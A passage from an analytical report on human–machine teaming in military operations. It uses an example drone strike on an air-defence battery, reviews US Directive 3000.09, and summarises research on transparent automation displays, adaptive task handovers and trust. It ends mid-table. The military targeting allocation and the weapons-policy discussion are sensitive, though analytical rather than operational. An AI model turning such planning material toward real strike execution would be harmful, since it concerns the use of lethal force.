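| Estimate harm to civilians | Planning staff | Software maps shared power and data lines | Commander | The estimate lapses at the time limit |
| Fly the route | Uncrewed aircraft | Pilot reports new threats | Pilot | Aircraft fly a stored route to a holding point |
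| Find and locate radars | Uncrewed aircraft | Pilot's sensors give a second bearing | Pilot can reject a track | Aircraft keep searching and store the results |
| Confirm that a radar belongs to the named battery | Pilot | Aircraft send a picture, location and confidence | Commander | The radar counts as unconfirmed |
| Authorise the weapon | Pilot | Aircraft check the area and time limit | Commander; software blocks a shot outside the limits | No release |
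| Guide the weapon | Weapon | Aircraft update the battery's position | Pilot, up to a set point | Weapon continues only while it can still track the authorised battery |
| Judge the damage | Pilot | Aircraft take pictures | Commander, over any second strike | Aircraft store the pictures and do not strike again |

The dependence in the fifth row is hard in both directions. The aircraft can locate a radar and usually recognise its type, but they can't reliably tell the named battery from a decoy. The pilot is too far away to get the picture herself. She must be able to see how old the picture is, predict when the aircraft will reach their firing position, and order them to wait. The picture should come from a camera, because a second look at the same radar signal would add little. The dependence on a second bearing in the fourth row is soft, so the strike can go ahead without it.

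The final column is a second allocation, for a team that has lost contact. In the table, the strike needs the link twice, once to confirm the battery and once to authorise the weapon. If the link works 70% of the time and outages during the two exchanges are independent, both exchanges succeed only 49% of the time. If one jammer blocks both or neither, the figure is 70%. Combining the exchanges into one message makes the figure 70% in either case, but removes the pause in which the pilot might reconsider.

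The second row requires a person who can finish the job alone. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulated the planning of a comparable strike, a cyberattack that would shut down an air-defence network for 60 minutes but might also cut hospital data links and maritime traffic controls. A simulated planner and AI weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The AI's authority rose with trust and shared awareness and fell with uncertainty.

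For the first half hour, the AI's authority rose gradually. Then trust collapsed and the AI abruptly lost its authority. The model is a set of equations with chosen starting values and no human participants, so it can't predict how often this would happen. But the result is a case to plan for, in which the staff have to finish an estimate after withdrawing a machine that was doing part of it.

A commander who expects heavy jamming has two ways to avoid depending on the link in the last minutes, and US policy treats them very differently. The pilot can confirm the named battery and authorise the attack on it earlier, while the link still works, or the commander can let the aircraft attack any radar of that type inside the area.

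### What US policy requires

The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the first version to November 2012 and the latest update it records to January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so anyone who must comply may need to check for a newer version.

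The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot. It does set several requirements that bear directly on allocation:

- The interface must be understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform.
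- It must give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.
- The military services must certify that operators have the training to exercise that judgement.

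The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, although it may find, track and prioritise them and choose when to fire.

A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. Authorising the named battery in advance therefore keeps the weapon in the strike above semi-autonomous, as long as the weapon can stay on that battery. Permission to attack any radar of a certain type makes it autonomous.

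An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons, such as those that protect a crewed ship or a base from sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people. A weapon used to strike an air-defence battery would not be exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

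The directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which worries some analysts. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike should count as an autonomous weapon, even if it runs far from any munition. This would close a gap, because an operator who approves a target from a list may have had little influence over which targets were listed. But CSIS would also include any military software agent whose actions can lead to destruction, and that could cover much of the planning software in the first two rows of the table. A test based on who selects the target would be narrower and easier to apply.

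Lawmakers have not settled what human judgement means either. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill does not specify what human judgement would involve. Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording also leaves the designer to work out, for each task, what the person must know and how long she needs to decide.

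## Designing displays that show what the machine is doing

The pilot in the strike example needs a display that shows how old a picture is and predicts when her aircraft will reach their firing position. Researchers call a display transparent to the extent that it lets the crew understand a machine's goal, the reasons for its actions, and the outcomes it predicts.

### Three levels on one display

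The best-known model of transparency comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what a machine can show into three levels, usually called the SAT levels. Level 1 is the machine's aims, state and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is the outcome it projects and how uncertain that projection is. The levels are meant to support Endsley's perception, understanding and projection.

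The table applies them to a display that Kimberly Stowers and colleagues built for an experiment, which Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) describe in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*. In this example, an agent offers an operator two plans for sending uncrewed vehicles to search for a man.

| Level | In words | In pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1: aims and actions | Send Hawk, a drone, and Panther, a ground vehicle | A map of each plan with its vehicles |
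| 2: reasoning | Hawk is the fastest drone, and Panther can avoid pedestrians | Faster vehicles are larger; criteria such as time and fuel run from left to right in order of importance |
| 3: projected outcome | Hawk should arrive first | A time marker on each vehicle; a circle for each plan, higher on the scale the better the plan should do |
| 3: uncertainty | The length of the search is unknown, and the plan assumes a short one | Faded vehicles and hollow circles |

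Suppose the operator has read a report that the man is hiding. At level 1, she sees only which vehicles would go. The reasoning shows that the agent favoured speed, and the uncertainty line shows that it assumed a short search, which her report contradicts. This gives her a specific reason to prefer the plan with more fuel.

In Endsley's theory each level of awareness builds on the one below, but a display based on the SAT model can skip a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this.

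### Two-way transparency and Lyons's model

In the 2014 model, information flows only from the machine to the crew. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) added a flow from the crew to the machine. A new plan changes the machine's reasons and forecasts, and a failed forecast makes it replan. The operator can step in at any of these points. For example, if an agent routes a vehicle around a bridge that engineers have just reopened, she can tell it to stop avoiding the bridge. The machine also shows its information about her tasks so that she can correct any errors.

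The paper argues that two-way communication would let operators ask for what they need and so avoid too much information, but leaves testing this to future work. Responding to a machine also takes attention. In a later Army-funded experiment, people found robots more likeable and intelligent when the robots asked for information as well as giving it, but missed more targets while working with those robots.

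Joseph Lyons had proposed a broader model in 2013. As Bhaskara explains it, the robot should convey four things about itself:

- its purpose, including whether it might ever override an order;
- its current task, progress and tendency to make errors;
- how it analyses information and reaches decisions;
- what it senses in its surroundings.

The machine should also convey its understanding of who is responsible for which task and whether its human teammate seems tired or overloaded. Lyons gives the example of a robot that combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over if an enemy compromises the sensors.

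Lyons's model covers much that a crew could learn before a mission, whereas the SAT levels mostly concern the decision at hand. That makes SAT easier to show on a screen, and Army researchers built most of their experiments around it. The 2018 version of SAT incorporates Lyons's point about roles. Neither model specifies how much information is enough.

### Choosing plans for several vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016) had university students direct uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. In each two-minute trial, an agent recommended Plan A, with Plan B as its second choice. The students also received intelligence messages that the agent did not have, and in three of every eight trials these made Plan B the better choice. The display showed the plans alone, with the agent's reasons, or with both reasons and uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's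 speed.

The first two columns below come from the results in Bhaskara. The other two are calculated from the first two, given that the agent was right in five trials out of eight.

| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Accepted advice overall | Chose the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

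Always accepting Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time, so the students did better than the agent even with the barest display. Better displays helped them much more, but the students followed the agent about equally often with all three displays, so an agreement score would not have shown the improvement.

In the study by Cha and colleagues, showing uncertainty increased rejection of wrong advice by 14 points and acceptance of right advice by only 2 points. Response time and reported workload did not change. Cha and colleagues describe the extra benefit as minimal, which is fair for right advice but understates the effect on wrong advice.

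The display in this experiment was always accurate. The agent made mistakes only because it lacked facts the students had, so they could find the mistakes by comparing its reasons with their messages. A classifier fooled by a decoy is a harder case, because its displayed reasons and confidence will be wrong too.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the redesigned display in the first table, which separated projected outcomes from uncertainty. Performance was again best when the display showed everything, and workload did not rise. But the students took longer to respond, and Bhaskara notes that they rated the fullest display the least usable. The early report of the experiment did not include the full acceptance rates or the statistical tests needed to judge how reliable these differences were.

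### Route advice for a convoy

In the next experiment, extra detail made people worse at spotting bad advice. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people aged 18 to 32 supervise a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle. An agent called RoboLeader suggested detours, and 66% of its suggestions were right. Messages from command helped the participants tell which hazards were real. At the same time, they had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from command.

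The researchers split the participants into three groups. The first group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. The second also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third saw the reason and when it was reported, for example, one hour ago.

People who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the recommendation. Adding the report's age removed most of that benefit. Reported workload did not differ between the groups, although the researchers had predicted that too much information would overload people. Ambiguity explains the result better than overload does, and Wright and colleagues stress it in their conclusions. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has cleared or thickened, and a busy operator who can't tell which may accept the advice.

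A display should still show the age of its data, which the pilot in the strike needs to know, but it also has to show what that age implies. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which colours showed how reliable each source was, taking the age of its information into account. When the task was demanding, performance dropped less with this display than with an ordinary decision aid. A convoy commander would probably find "Fog report one hour old, may have cleared" more useful than the time alone.

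In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about the alternative route as well as the original one. Showing reasons for the advice now had little effect on how readily people accepted bad advice, perhaps because they could compare the routes themselves. Showing the report's age was still associated with quicker decisions and worse performance. When the display included reasons, people who had rated themselves as less prone to complacency performed better than the rest.

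### A robot in the squad

The Autonomous Squad Member was a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad and chose its own actions. Soldiers under fire have no time to read paragraphs, so its designers aimed for a display of icons that soldiers could understand at a glance.

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, compared three groups. The first saw the robot's status, the second saw its status and reasoning, and the third saw both of these plus its projected resource losses and how uncertain those projections were. The second group trusted the robot most. The groups did not differ in situation awareness or workload.

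Selkowitz and colleagues then showed each participant four versions, adding uncertainty separately from projected outcomes. When participants could see the robot's projections, they understood its reasons better, predicted its future state better and trusted it more. Adding uncertainty brought no further gain. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in understanding and 10% of the variation in trust. Understanding improved only when the display added projections, even though the robot's reasons were already on the screen. The information that designers classify as level 2 may therefore not be what gives operators level 2 awareness.

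A later experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Cha and colleagues summarise, varied the robot's reliability as well as its display. The fuller display showed the logic behind the robot's goal, reasoning and projection. In the unreliable condition, the robot sometimes misidentified the squad's actions. For instance, when the soldiers got down to crawl under an obstacle, it treated this as taking cover from gunfire and began evasive action.

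The extra explanation did not improve performance or participants' understanding of the robot's reasoning. The robot's errors lowered their trust, and they later rated it as less reliable even when it was making no mistakes. That effect faded as the robot kept working properly, but participants' confidence in their own ability to judge its reliability did not recover.

The task was easy, so a better display had little room to improve performance. But the robot's explanation could be clear and still rest on a wrong premise. A display can show a soldier that the robot is running because it has classified the squad as under fire, but it can't correct the robot's inability to tell crawling from taking cover.

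### What the reviews find

Bhaskara reviewed five early research efforts, including most of those above. Adding the machine's reasons to the display generally improved performance, but adding further information did not reliably help. In a route-planning task for a squad and its robot, people who saw predictions used more fuel than people who saw only reasons. Workload did not change in the three studies that measured it, and response time usually didn't either. Findings on trust and usability were inconsistent.

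Later reviews and meta-analyses have been more encouraging. They generally link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher workload. Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a 2024 systematic review and experiments on automated collision avoidance for ships. It found that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload, and concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision.

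The evidence that transparency improves performance is fairly good, at least for displays that show the machine's reasons, but the evidence on trust is mixed. Studies usually find no change in workload, though Army aviators in a 2025 simulator study reported higher workload with a more transparent display. Even when workload stays the same, a slower response like the one Stowers and colleagues found can matter in combat.

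### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use the label "high transparency" for different information. In that condition, Mercado and colleagues added information about uncertainty, Selkowitz and colleagues added predictions, and Wright and colleagues added the age of a report. A designer could not use an average of the three results to decide which of these to put on a screen.

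Time pressure probably also matters. Showing uncertainty helped students who had two minutes to choose a plan, but it did not help people monitoring the squad robot. Cha and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty is more useful in planning than in rapid decisions. But the two sets of experiments also differed in their tasks, robots and displays, so time pressure is a reasonable but unproven explanation. Bhaskara lists the effect of time pressure among the questions the early studies left open.

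How a display shows uncertainty can also determine whether people use that information. People tend to underrate changes near the ends of a probability scale. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz (2002) in which people identified icons as hostile or friendly. Participants did better when uncertain icons were only blurred than when a probability accompanied them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend ranges or graphics over bare numbers, but acknowledge that the literature is far from clear on the best method.

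Graphics can be ambiguous too. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which an icon's opacity shows how well a vehicle suits the mission. On the display by Stowers and colleagues, a faded icon shows that a vehicle is uncertain. An operator who moved between the two could mistake an uncertain vehicle for an unsuitable one, so an armed force would do well to give opacity the same meaning on all its displays.

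Most of the participants were not trained crews. Cha and colleagues explain that the researchers simplified the vehicle and squad-robot displays to suit inexperienced university participants. A trained operator may not need all the reasons that a display gives students, and she may notice an implausible reason that they would accept, so tests on professionals are especially useful. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 nautical navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. The navigators had to interpret information from an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They are closer to a military crew than students are, but the study did not include an adversary trying to deceive their sensors.

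### Does transparency calibrate trust?

Chen and colleagues wrote that a display that shows a machine to be unreliable should lower trust in it. Yet later papers often report higher trust as a benefit without showing that the trust was warranted.

A better test is to measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the gap between these rates grew from 31 percentage points when the display showed only the agent's plans to 54 when it added reasons and 70 when it also showed uncertainty. Participants also trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with plans only, so trust and judgement both improved in this case.

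A display that increases trust need not improve decisions. If a more persuasive display had led the same students to accept 90% of right advice and 75% of wrong advice, they would probably have reported more trust. But the gap between those two rates would have shrunk to 15 points, and the students would have chosen the better plan 66% of the time instead of 68%.

In the first convoy experiment, trust was lowest among people who saw only the reason, even though they were the best at resisting bad advice. It was highest among those who saw the report's age, though the differences were small. In the squad-robot studies, participants had no advice to accept or reject, so their higher trust can't show whether they would have relied on the robot at the right times.

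Transparency seems most likely to calibrate trust when the crew can check the machine's claims against information the machine doesn't have. The students could compare the agent's reasons with their intelligence messages. Without an independent source, a crew can judge only whether an explanation sounds plausible, and a wrong explanation may sound as plausible as a right one.

### What to show, and when

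A designer can keep information on the screen continuously, provide it on request or change it with the phase of the mission. Continuous display has the most evidence because nearly all the experiments above used it. It suits a few icons that the crew can read at a glance. It becomes riskier as the amount of text grows, since responses were slower with the vehicle display that showed the most information.

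Showing detail on request keeps the screen clear, and Cha and colleagues recommend it for the squad robot's underlying logic. The version of the multi-vehicle system designed for trained military operators also lets them ask why the agent prefers a plan. But the experiments did not compare detail on request with detail that is always visible. Chen and colleagues warn that drop-down menus add workload because the operator has to remember each value after the menu closes. Operators who trust the machine too much are also the least likely to ask for detail. A sensible compromise is to keep serious uncertainty visible and show the full reasoning when the operator presses a button.

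A display that changes by phase would suit both planning and rapid decisions. Before the strike on the air-defence battery, the pilot could see all three levels for each route. During the attack, she might see only the aircraft's next action, its expected result and any doubt that should stop the shot. She would have even less room for detail if she commanded the aircraft from a tablet.

The order of information matters in planning too. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 1997 flight-planning study in which 36% of the people who saw a poor recommendation before exploring the options themselves chose it. If there is time, the display could let the pilot compare routes before it shows the agent's recommendation.

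A lost radio link needs its own display. Chen and colleagues propose marking where contact failed, where the vehicle was heading, where its instructions will take it now and where it will go once contact returns. For the pilot in the strike, the map would show the stored route to the holding point. It should also label the aircraft's position as a prediction, since she can't check it until the link returns.

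## Shifting tasks between crew and machine during a mission

The task table for the strike sets who does what before take-off, and this changes only if the link fails. The pilot's workload will change far more often. She may have little to do on the way to the coast and then, within a minute, have to confirm the battery, answer her commander and evade a missile. Adaptive automation takes on or gives back tasks during the mission, according to the operator's state or the situation. It could relieve the pilot when she is overloaded and keep her busy when she has little to do, but she can lose track of who is doing what with each handover.

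### The adaptive loop

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, describe a loop of three steps that repeats throughout a flight:

1. Monitor. Sensors record the pilot's heart rate, pupils or eye movements, while software follows her control inputs and the phase of flight.
2. Estimate. A model converts these signals into an estimate of her workload, fatigue or attention.
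3. Adapt. If the estimate rises above an upper limit, the machine takes a task or offers to. If it drops below a lower limit, the machine gives one back.

The third step requires several more decisions, such as which task to move and for how long. A pilot evading a missile might be glad to hand over the radio but not the flight controls, and the system can't tell from a workload score of 80 out of 100 which of the two tasks is overloading her.

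Some systems only redirect the pilot's attention, which makes the loop easier to follow. Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, used an eye tracker to record the altitude on the display each time a pilot looked at it. Software then compared that figure with the current altitude:

awareness deviation = 1 − e^(−d/c)

Here d is the difference between the two altitudes, and c is a difference that matters for the task, set at 200 feet. The score is zero when the pilot looks, then rises towards 1 as the aircraft drifts. If the score stayed above 0.6 for two seconds, a voice said "altitude". With these settings, the alert required an unseen change of about 183 feet.

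Ten pilots noticed changes faster with the alerts on, and did better on tasks where they could not predict the changes. They all flew without alerts first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The pilots' opinions were mixed because of false alarms and because nobody had told them how the system worked. The method assumes that pilots register any number they look at.

### What triggers a change

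| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission event | A missile warning moves the radio to the machine | Crews can predict it | It ignores whether this pilot needs help |
| Performance | The machine helps when the pilot strays from her altitude | It responds to a real problem | The error comes first, and the measure disappears once the machine has the task |
| Physiology | The pilot's pupils widen or her heart rhythm changes | It may detect strain before an error | Signals are noisy, vary between people and don't identify the cause |
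| Model | Software adds up the demands of the tasks due in the next minute | It can act early and identify the task | It depends on an accurate plan |

Physiological signals are the most ambitious trigger for shifting tasks and probably the furthest from operational use. Vogl and colleagues consider it infeasible for now to turn raw signals into useful action, so they used a model in place of that step. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested guidance that changed with a pilot's estimated mental load in a virtual-reality cockpit, and compared it with a paper checklist and random feedback. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, but other studies should copy the random control, because it tests whether guidance timed by sensors works better than guidance given at random moments.

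### Adaptive and adaptable systems

In an adaptable system, only the operator changes the division of tasks. The US Army flew one on a Black Hawk helicopter, although the system was named "mission-adaptive." *Flight Test Results for a New Mission-Adaptive Autonomy System* (2016) describes software that could avoid obstacles and threats and find places to land, but the pilot selected these functions and could redirect them at any time.

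In an adaptable system, only the pilot reassigns tasks, so the changes never surprise her. But she must notice that she is overloaded and then delegate tasks when she has the least attention to spare. An adaptive system removes that burden by reassigning tasks itself, but it may move a task she was about to deal with.

A common compromise is for the machine to propose a change and the pilot to accept or refuse it. In the Rafale simulation by Paul and colleagues, where the AI worked this way, participants rated their alertness at 2.75 out of 5 without help, 3 with the autopilot and 4.4 with the AI. This is mild evidence against the worry that help makes pilots drowsy, though the fixed order of conditions weakens this result as it does the others. Paul and colleagues would also let a future version act without asking when the pilot has no time to reply.

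### From the Pilot's Associate to the Munich helicopter

In the 1980s DARPA and the US Air Force developed the Pilot's Associate, software meant to help a fighter pilot much as a capable colleague would. Merkel (1987) was already considering a helicopter version in *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate*. The Army later paid for one, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, under a five-year, $80 million contract.

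Miller (1999) explains in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* that the software held a network of all the tasks the crew could perform. It inferred from the crew's actions which tasks they were doing and rearranged the displays to suit. If a crew began evasive manoeuvres, for example, threat symbols could replace navigation symbols on the map, even when the sensors had missed the threat.

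Eight pilots flew realistic missions in a simulator. They flew half of the missions with the associate and half with the same advanced sensors and weapons but no associate. Their reported workload averaged 46 out of 100 with the associate and 57 without it. The software sometimes inferred that a crew was reacting to a threat when they meant to fly past it. Even so, all eight pilots left every display function on during the full missions, though they could have switched any of them off. Miller thinks a simple display may have helped them tolerate the mistakes. Its four small buttons showed the tasks the software had inferred, and a pilot could press one to correct it.

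The associate moved information around the cockpit but did not reassign any tasks. Its designers had planned to include automatic task allocation in the trial but ran out of time and money.

Axel Schulte's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich built a software associate that can take over tasks from a helicopter crew who also command several drones. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) explains that the associate can help when the crew neglects a task, when it predicts a peak in workload, or when there is a critical event such as a system failure. To predict a peak, the software rates each task's demands on eight mental resources, including spatial vision and speech. It then combines the ratings for all the tasks due at the same time, allowing for conflicts between them. For example, two visual tasks add more load than one visual task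 and one spoken task.

The associate gives as little help as it can:

- If the crew are not working on a problem but could handle it, a message draws their attention to it.
- If the extra task would overload them, the associate simplifies the situation, for instance by offering a solution at the press of a button or by automating more of a task.
- If they cannot cope and the risk is high, it takes over the task.

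In one simulated mission, a pilot took off in a heavily loaded helicopter as enemy troops approached. He was so busy flying and checking his position that he did not complete the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The associate took over the checklist. The pilot later rated this intervention 6 out of 7 for support and 5 for how clear its strategy was.

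Brand and Schulte examined 45 interventions with the crews. Pilots felt supported in 84% of them and found 87% useful, but clearly understood which type of help they were getting in only 78%. The associate also prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. The study had no comparison group without the associate, so the crews might have caught some of these errors themselves. The ratings also leave out the occasions when the associate should have stepped in and didn't.

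An associate that works from a plan has trouble when the plan no longer fits the situation. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023) proposes inferring the pilot's current intent, but this brings back the American associate's problem of false inferences.

The group's gaze-based alerts had a different problem in a fighter. In *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*, Schwerd and Schulte tried them with three German fighter pilots, who liked the idea and found indications on the map especially helpful. But when a pilot concentrated on one demanding task, he stopped looking at everything else, so the system sent more prompts, which he ignored. In a few cases, pilots also stopped checking a display because they expected a spoken message to tell them what was on it. Schwerd and Schulte suggest holding back prompts until the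 pilot finishes the task, or interrupting more forcefully if the matter is critical.

### Voluntary and forced handovers

These trials mostly measured whether pilots liked the help. In 2025, Vogl and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory compared ways of handing over a task. They tested 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: keeping a drifting circle on a target, responding to warning lights, retuning a radio on hearing a call sign, and balancing fuel between tanks. The automation could do any of the four, but its performance was deliberately limited to scores of about 80% (85% for the circle task). It estimated workload from a table of scores for all 192 combinations of tasks, not from measurements of the aviator's heart or eyes.

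With voluntary handovers, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task and green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. With forced handovers, the software reassigned the task, and the aviator could neither refuse nor reverse the change. The opaque display had only the switches. The transparent display added a panel with the workload estimate, the limits that triggered a change, and some controls over how the automation made its decisions. Each aviator used each of the four combinations of handover and display for ten minutes, in varying order.

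Vogl and colleagues combined their many measures into three sets. In the table, η² is roughly the share of variation that a design choice explains after allowing for differences between people.

| Set of measures | Transparent or opaque | Voluntary or forced | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | p = .002, η² = .35 | p = .205, η² = .07 | p = .006, η² = .29 |
| Situation awareness | p = .005, η² = .29 | p < .001, η² = .58 | p = .012, η² = .24 |
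| Trust | p = .098, η² = .11 | p = .002, η² = .34 | p = .131, η² = .10 |

They conclude that transparency raised workload and did not reliably raise trust, while voluntary handovers improved both trust and comprehension. They recommend opaque displays and voluntary handovers by default, with transparency reserved for training, quieter phases and when the pilot requests it.

The averages behind these results support the advice on handovers better than the advice on displays. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of some scores for their analysis. The next table restores the original signs, so higher is better in the first six rows.

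| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
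| Reported workload (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Voluntary handovers greatly improved performance on the radio task, by 14 points with the opaque display and 36 with the transparent one. Comprehension scores also rose, but partly because one question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which an aviator who had operated the switches would naturally remember. Perception was worse with voluntary handovers (p = .020), perhaps because considering each suggestion took attention away from the instruments.

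The trust result is weaker than its p-value suggests. Aviators' answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between conditions. Of the individual measures, only the time they spent looking at the fuel task while the machine was doing it differed significantly. Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as more trust, and more trust as better calibration. But the automation was far from perfect, so an aviator who looked away may have been complacent. The paper does not report how often aviators caught the automation's mistakes, which would have helped distinguish well-calibrated trust from complacency.

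The aviators also had more choice over what to automate when handovers were voluntary. A pilot who can choose will tend to hand over tasks she doesn't feel she needs to watch, and she will then watch them less even if her trust in the machine hasn't changed.

Forced handovers in this experiment were unusually strict because the aviator could not take a task back. A machine that acts first but lets the aviator immediately reverse the change might do much better, but the experiment did not test one.

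### Should displays be opaque by default?

Vogl and colleagues write that the transparent display made multitasking and the monitoring of warning lights worse, but their table of averages shows the reverse. The displays differed significantly on only these two workload measures, so whether the transparent display raised or lowered measured workload depends on whether the text or the table is correct. The aviators did not report higher workload with the transparent display (p = .765).

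The report is also inconsistent about projection. The discussion of results says projection was better with the opaque display, the averages strongly favour the transparent one, and the conclusion credits both. A reversed sign in the analysis or a labelling mistake in the table could explain the conflict, but the report does not establish whether the discussion or the table is right. If the table is right, the case for opaque displays rests mainly on comprehension, where their advantage was clear with forced handovers (0.70 against 0.57) and slight with voluntary ones (0.85 against 0.82).

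Even if transparency did raise workload, the experiment tested one extra panel, with settings to adjust, alongside four tasks that already filled the aviator's time. A short spoken message might not add as much work.

Experiments with the Munich associate suggest the opposite. In *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues, 2018), the associate communicated more like a human crew member, and situation awareness improved. In *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020), its messages were designed around the SAT levels, and both awareness and performance improved. Both experiments used simulated helicopter missions, which are closer to a real cockpit than a desktop task battery.

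"Default to opaque" is therefore too strong, since even the opaque display had switches that showed which tasks the machine had. The pilot should always be able to see that, along with a warning of the next change. The workload graph and its limits can stay hidden until the pilot asks for them. The American and German results are compatible on this point.

### Hazards of handing tasks back and forth

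A badly tuned system can pass the same task back and forth with the pilot. Suppose it takes over the radio when the pilot's estimated workload exceeds 80 and returns it when workload falls below 70, and the radio accounts for 15 points. At 82, the system takes the radio and workload drops to 67. It then gives the radio back, and workload returns to 82. To prevent this, the gap between the limits must be at least as large as the load the task adds, so limits of 80 and 60 would work here. A noisy estimate requires a wider gap or a minimum time between changes, but if either is too large, the pilot may sit idle long after the busy period has ended.

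Surprise is harder to prevent. If the machine takes over the radio while the pilot is reaching for it, she may enter a frequency that has no effect. If it hands the radio back without her noticing, nobody answers the next call. The Munich associate announces each task it takes over, as a human colleague might say "I have the radio", and lists it on a display. But Brand and Schulte want it to announce changes in advance, so that the pilot has a chance to prepare.

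Adaptive automation may also weaken pilots' ability to fly by hand under pressure. Vogl and colleagues note the general concern that pilots who rely too much on automation get less practice. A workload-based system returns tasks to the pilot when workload is low and takes them over when it is high, so she could log many hours of manual flying but hardly any under pressure. If the automation failed when workload was high, she would have to take over every task in the conditions she had practised least. Her total manual hours would not show this gap, so a squadron would have to record how much she flies by hand at high workload.

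Handing a task back to the pilot is usually more dangerous than handing it to the machine. A pilot who suddenly gets control of an aircraft needs to know its speed, height and next turn before she can do anything useful. Recovery after a forced handover can be slow because she has to work these out while already flying. Vogl and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which forced takeovers slowed people's responses, but they did not measure recovery time in their own. If the machine can still fly the aircraft, it should keep doing so until the pilot confirms that she has control.

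The machine should take control without waiting for consent when the pilot is unconscious or seconds from hitting the ground. Automatic ground-collision avoidance is the clearest example. For such emergencies, Vogl and colleagues recommend that the system give the pilot a clear reason for taking control and a quick way to get it back.

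## Measuring whether a crew trusts the machine

In the handover experiment by Vogl and colleagues, aviators looked less at an automated task when they had chosen to automate it, but their answers to a trust questionnaire hardly changed. Whether voluntary handovers raised trust therefore depends on which measure one accepts. Trust is an attitude, so researchers can only infer it. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found about thirty ways of doing so and sorted them into three groups.

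| Family | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
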